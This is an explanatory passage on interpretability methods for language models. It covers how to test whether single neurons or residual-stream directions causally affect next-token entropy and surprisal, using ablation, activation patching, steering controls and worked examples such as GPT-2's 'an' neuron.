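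Methods that estimate a neuron's importance from its direct effect on the logits also miss entropy neurons. The usual method, direct logit attribution, treats the divisor as fixed, which hides most of an entropy neuron's effect. When Baroni and colleagues applied this method to the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, its estimates were off by 49 per cent on average.

A test on single neurons may well find a correlation with the entropy of the next prediction, but the sign of that correlation doesn't reliably show how the neuron affects entropy. A positive correlation could mean that the neuron raises entropy, or that it responds to whatever makes the prediction uncertain. A neuron that raises entropy can even have a negative correlation with it. Suppose a neuron is active only in repeated text, where it raises entropy from 0.3 bits to 1 bit, while entropy elsewhere is 4 bits. The neuron is then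 most active where entropy is lowest, although its only effect is to raise entropy.

A researcher can easily separate the two directions for a neuron in the last layer. The neuron's output goes only to the final normalization and the unembedding at the same position, so recomputing the entropy with the neuron held at its average activation takes little computation. The correlation between the activation and this recomputed entropy shows whether the neuron responds to confident or uncertain predictions. The actual entropy minus the recomputed entropy shows how much the neuron's departure from its average changed the entropy. In the repeated-text example, the activation would correlate negatively with the recomputed entropy and positively with this difference.

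## From correlation to cause: what interventions add

Holding a neuron at its average activation and recomputing the entropy is an intervention, because the researcher changes an activation and observes the effect on the output. A correlation can't replace this test. A language model calculates its predictions from its activations, so the rest of the model is always a function that predicts the next prediction's entropy perfectly from those activations. It is therefore not very surprising when a simpler function, such as a straight line, predicts it fairly well.

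The neuron can't change the incoming token's surprisal, but the two could still correlate because the same text and weights determine both.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether two things vary together from whether changing one changes the other. Evidence about the first question doesn't answer the second. For surprisal and entropy, the second question has two versions. Researchers have to change the text to test whether surprisal influences a neuron, and change the neuron to test whether it influences the prediction.

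### Many predictions have the same entropy

In the milk example, the entropy was 1.75 bits, with "coffee" at a probability of 0.5 and "glass" at 0.125. If those two words swap probabilities, "glass" becomes the most likely word, but the entropy stays the same. The four probabilities can be assigned to the four words in twelve ways, all with the same entropy. A neuron that promotes "coffee" could be very active in some of these cases and inactive in others, and we couldn't tell which from the entropy.

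A neuron's effect on entropy also depends on what the model would have predicted without it. Suppose a last-layer neuron adds $u_i$ to the logit of token $i$ for each unit of activation, and ignore changes in the final normalization. A small rise in the activation $a$ then changes the entropy, in nats, at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{da} = -\sum_i p_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})\,\ln p_i$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the $u_i$, weighted by probability. Entropy falls if the neuron promotes tokens that are already probable, and rises if it promotes improbable ones.

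A neuron that always adds 1 to the logit of "an" can raise or lower entropy, depending on how probable "an" already was. Suppose the only alternative is "a". If "an" starts with a probability of 0.1, the neuron raises it to 0.23, and entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.78 bits. If "an" starts at 0.9, the neuron raises it to 0.96, and entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.24 bits. Whether the neuron raises or lowers entropy on average therefore depends on how many contexts of each kind the sample contains.

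### Information that later layers ignore

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that later layers may never use a property that a decoder can read from the activations. The decoder may also be reading something correlated with the property, such as word frequency.

Correlation can overstate or understate causal importance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the last layer, a decoder could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at those positions changed the answer, even though a decoder recovered little about the count. So a weak correlation is not good evidence that a neuron is unimportant.

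One way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see what the model gets wrong. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that how well a decoder recovers the information need not correlate with how much the task depends on it, according to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026).

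### Testing a candidate neuron

Suppose a researcher uses a regression to find a neuron whose activation magnitude rises with the entropy of the next prediction. The researcher could then test the neuron on documents left out of the regression.

1. Remove the neuron's variation by holding it at its average activation, and measure the change in entropy.
2. Replace its activation with the one from a matched text where the next token is more predictable, then do the reverse.
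3. Raise and lower the activation in small steps, staying within the range it has on ordinary text.
4. Make changes of the same size to randomly chosen neurons in the same layer.
5. Check for side effects by recording the next token's surprisal, how often the top prediction changes, and the KL divergence between the old and new predictions.

The effect of removing a neuron can look mild or severe depending on what value replaces its activation. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama overwrote a random half of the values inside Mistral 7B's attention layers. The model's top prediction was right 60 per cent of the time before the change, 50 per cent when they used each value's average, 48 per cent when they used zero, and only 18 to 27 per cent when they used values recorded on random or machine-generated text. MLP neurons may behave differently,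 and those replacement texts were unusually odd.

Replacing a value with one from another text is more precise, because the researcher chooses how the texts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends this method, called activation patching. A suitable pair here might be "The capital of France is" and "The pride of France is", since the first has a much more predictable continuation. If patching the neuron's activation from the first text into the second lowers entropy, that activation is sufficient for at least part of the difference. If patching the activation from the second text into the first raises entropy, the original activation was necessary to keep entropy that low. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are separate findings, and that neither can be assumed to hold for kinds of text the researcher didn't test. Using many pairs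 helps, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses 145 pairs of factual prompts, patching each pair in both directions.

The random neurons in step 4 should change the residual stream by the same amount. If the neuron's activation goes from $a$ to $a'$, the vector it adds changes by a length of

$$|a - a'| \cdot \|w_{out}\|$$

If a neuron's output vector has length 3, changing its activation from 5 to 1 changes the residual stream by 12. To match that, the activation of a comparison neuron with an output vector of length 2 would have to change by 6. If its activation never varies that much on ordinary text, it's better to pick another comparison neuron.

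This comparison is especially important when the outcome is entropy. Removing almost any component tends to shorten the residual-stream vector, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number, which lowers entropy. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how this divisor changed when they replaced the output of one attention head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens when they set the output to zero, on 99 per cent when they used the head's average output, and on 91 per cent when they used its output from other text. Without a control, a researcher could therefore conclude that neurons all over the network have a special role in raising entropy.

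| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removal changes entropy more than it does for random neurons | The model's confidence on these texts depends on the neuron | What the neuron responds to |
| Removal changes nothing | The model manages without the neuron's variation | Whether other components made up for it |
| A replaced activation moves entropy towards the other text's entropy | The neuron carries part of the difference between the texts | Whether it does so on other texts |
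| Raising and lowering the activation moves entropy in opposite directions | The neuron can change confidence | Whether the model uses it this way |
| Entropy changes, but so do many top predictions | The neuron affects the output | Whether confidence is a side effect of promoting particular tokens, or of general damage |

### When other components hide the effect

The second row of the table is the hardest to interpret. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer increased another's effect, which partly made up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an OR gate. If either of two neurons is enough to keep entropy low, removing just one doesn't raise it, and a researcher who tests neurons one at a time will dismiss both. Putting either neuron's original activation back into a run where both are disrupted would restore the low entropy, so patching in that direction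 finds them. If the model needs both neurons to keep entropy low, only removal finds them.

Rushing and Nanda looked for this compensation, known as self-repair, on ordinary text. In their example, an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing the head's output lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

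They attribute a considerable part of it, possibly 30 per cent, to the final normalization. With no other compensation, the change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the lost contribution is 0.5, and the old divisor is 2 per cent larger than the new one. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A tiny change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, without any other component changing its output.

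Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the rest isn't a reaction to damage. They had four models judge statements as true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron in layer 18 accounted for about 53 per cent of the preference for the right answer, while a neuron in layer 23 normally worked slightly against it. As they weakened and then reversed the layer 18 neuron's signal, the layer 23 neuron opposed the right answer less and eventually supported it. For most of the later components they tested, the contribution changed in a straight line with the signal, which suggests that these components always respond in proportion to it and don't switch on when it disappears.

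They also found a way to compare removals. Let $a$ be the neuron's activation on the text being tested and $a'$ its activation on the opposite statement. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

The dose is 1 if the neuron's activation is unchanged, 0 at the midpoint between the two activations, and −1 if the neuron takes the value from the opposite statement. If the activations are 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2. If they are 6 and 5, it is a dose of −11. In both cases, zeroing the neuron gives it a much stronger version of the opposite signal instead of a neutral value, and how much stronger depends on the pair of texts. These results come from one kind of question with a one-word answer, so the straight-line relationships may not hold for entropy on ordinary text, but the dose calculation applies to any pair of texts.

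To detect hidden effects, a researcher can freeze all later layers and measure only the neuron's direct effect, or remove a whole group of neurons at once. Arora and colleagues used group removal to test their subject-verb agreement neurons. When they held roughly 200 of these neurons at their average values, the model lost almost all of its preference for the correct verb, so nothing outside the group could take over their role.

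### Steering surprisal and entropy in Llama-3.1-70B

G. and Lindsey carried out the most relevant interventions, though on directions in the residual stream rather than on single neurons. When hidden vectors are grouped by the incoming token's surprisal and each group is averaged, the averages lie in order along a curve. At layer 21 of 80, they found such curves for all eight quantities they tried, including the entropy of the next prediction and running averages of entropy. Quantities that rise and fall together tend to produce similar curves, so a curve is weak evidence that the model uses any particular one of them.

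To test for use, they steered the model, which means adding a vector to its activations while it runs. If $\mu_k$ is the average of group $k$ and $\bar{\mu}$ is the overall average, each hidden vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + f\,(\mu_k - \bar{\mu})$$

where $f$ sets the strength.

| | Steering along the entropy curve | Steering along the surprisal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Strength $f$ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
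| Layers changed | 4 to 20 | 0 to 39 |
| Test contexts | 8 chats and 8 web texts | 10 for each level of starting entropy |
| Effect on output entropy | 0.04 nats in chats, 0.06 on web text | Roughly as large as the range of the groups |

The entropy groups came from the model's own replies and ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats. If this representation controlled the model's confidence, steering from the lowest group to the highest should have raised output entropy by about 0.93 nats. That would give a slope of about 1, but the fitted slopes were 0.011 for chats and 0.035 for web text. These slopes correspond to changes of only 0.01 and 0.03 nats over the whole range, so some of the small movement in the table was probably noise.

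Steering along the surprisal curve changed output entropy perhaps fifteen to twenty-five times as much as steering along the entropy curve over a comparable range. Moving towards the low-surprisal groups lowered output entropy, and moving towards the high-surprisal groups raised it.

It would be natural to conclude that the model computes its confidence partly from surprisal and merely happens to represent entropy.

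The difference in settings makes that conclusion less certain. The entropy steering stopped at layer 20, and G. and Lindsey report that the arrangement of the group averages changes around that layer on the model's own replies. Later layers may contain a representation of entropy that does have a causal effect, and this test would have missed it. A fair comparison would use the same layers, steering strengths and contexts for both curves.

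They also don't report steering with random directions. A random direction would be unlikely to lower entropy at one end and raise it at the other in every set of contexts, so the surprisal effect is probably real, but controls would help show what it depends on. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes a control that keeps the same examples but randomly flips the sign of each difference before averaging. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), directions learned from examples of a behavior shifted that behavior by 0.124 on average, while three kinds of control direction had almost no effect on it. One of the three kinds disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the learned directions did.

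Surprising tokens tend to be rare, so the high-surprisal averages probably also contain information about rarity, and steering towards them adds both. The most useful control for surprisal would be to average only over equally rare tokens, which would separate the two.

### Choosing the next token

G. and Lindsey's other test changed the text rather than the activations. This is the experiment in which they appended different tokens to a fixed context and found that excess surprisal predicted the change in entropy. They used 20 chat prompts and 50 web passages, and chose tokens at twenty different ranks in the model's predictions. In one example, the tokens included "were", "lived" and "built", in order of increasing surprisal.

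Because the context stays the same, differences in topic, position or earlier repetition can't explain the result, as they could in an ordinary regression. But the token itself changes, and "built" is rarer than "were" and is followed by different kinds of words. The test therefore shows that the choice of token affects entropy, but not that surprisal is the reason.

Another weakness of the fitted line is that it can slope upwards even when surprisal has no effect, because G. and Lindsey divide both the entropy change and the excess surprisal by the starting entropy $H$. Suppose the appended token always has a surprisal of 3 nats and the next entropy is always 2 nats. A context with $H = 1$ then has a relative excess surprisal of 2 and a relative entropy change of 1, while one with $H = 4$ has −0.25 and −0.5. A line through these points slopes upwards, although the next entropy doesn't depend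 on surprisal. Fitting a separate line for each context would avoid this.

Results from text that the base model generated are consistent with these tests. At low temperature, which makes the model choose probable tokens more often, the model's entropy fell as the text went on. It stayed about level at normal temperature and rose at high temperature. But low-temperature text tends to repeat itself, and repetition also lowers entropy.

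### From web text to the model's own replies

Different directions track surprisal and entropy on web text than on the model's own replies. When G. and Lindsey compared the base model on web text with the instruct model on its own replies, the average cosine similarity between matching groups was close to zero across all 80 layers. At layer 21 it was between −0.06 and −0.38, depending on the quantity.

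That comparison changes the model, the format and the text's author at once. So they also kept the instruct model and the chat format, and replaced only the assistant's replies with ones from a small Qwen model. The directions were still nearly orthogonal to those for the model's own replies. When the base and instruct models both read web text, their directions had a similarity of between 0.33 and 0.74 for every quantity except the entropy of the distribution the incoming token came from. The main difference therefore seems to be whether the model wrote the text.

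It is less clear whether the curves keep their shape. G. and Lindsey measured this with CKA, which ignores rotation. They report values of 0.2 to 0.5 in the main text, but at least 0.79 in the appendix for six of the eight quantities at layer 21.

For a regression, the change of direction is the bigger problem. Suppose that on web text the hidden vector moves 10 units along some direction for each nat of surprisal, and a regression is fitted to predict surprisal from movement along that direction. On the model's own replies, the vector also moves 10 units per nat, but in a direction with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the first. When surprisal rises by 1 nat, the vector therefore moves −1 unit along the original direction, and the regression predicts that surprisal has fallen by 0.1 nats.

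Single neurons could be affected in the same way, since each one receives input from the residual stream through fixed weights. The activation of a neuron whose weights line up with the web-text direction might correlate strongly with surprisal on web pages but hardly at all in chats. G. and Lindsey didn't measure neurons, so this is a prediction, but it is easy to check by fitting the regression on one kind of text and testing it on the other.

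### The "an" neuron

A 2023 study of GPT-2 Large shows how much more researchers can say about a neuron when they combine correlation with other evidence. It began with the question of how the model correctly predicts "an" instead of "a" when the choice depends on a word it has not yet produced.

The researchers found a text ending with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", after which the model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made the model favor "a". They then ran the lemon version and replaced activations in the layer 31 MLP with those from the apple version, one neuron at a time. Replacing the activation of neuron 892 recovered 50 per cent of the original difference between the logits of "an" and "a". Replacing the whole layer's activations recovered 49 per cent, so the other neurons in the layer contributed nothing overall.

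The neuron does this through its output vector, which is closely aligned with the embedding of "an". GPT-2 also uses that embedding to calculate the token's logit. The researchers then ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was.

These three kinds of evidence make up for one another's weaknesses. Patching used a single pair of prompts, but the correlation held over a large sample. Although the correlation alone could have had many causes, the weights show a direct route from the neuron to the token. None of this evidence tests whether the activation is necessary, because restoring it shows only that it is sufficient to recover part of the difference.

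Regressing this neuron's activation on entropy would probably have been misleading. The model tends to be confident when the neuron is most active, so the neuron's activation might well correlate negatively with entropy. But describing the neuron as "active when the model is confident" would leave out that it promotes "an".

Other neurons promote more than one word. One in layer 28 promotes both "though" and "however", so its activation predicts neither word very well. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) traces such neurons to the attention heads that activate them by checking whether a head's output aligns with the neuron's input weights.

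Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the source of the information about the coming word. They gave Qwen-3 models texts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant", and examined the models with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP with features that are mostly zero. Features for "accountant" were already active at "is". Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

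When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly, the effects were much weaker. The "accountant" features therefore work largely through later features that promote "a" or "an". The "accountant" features made almost no difference when the right answer was "a", the more common word and the models' default prediction.
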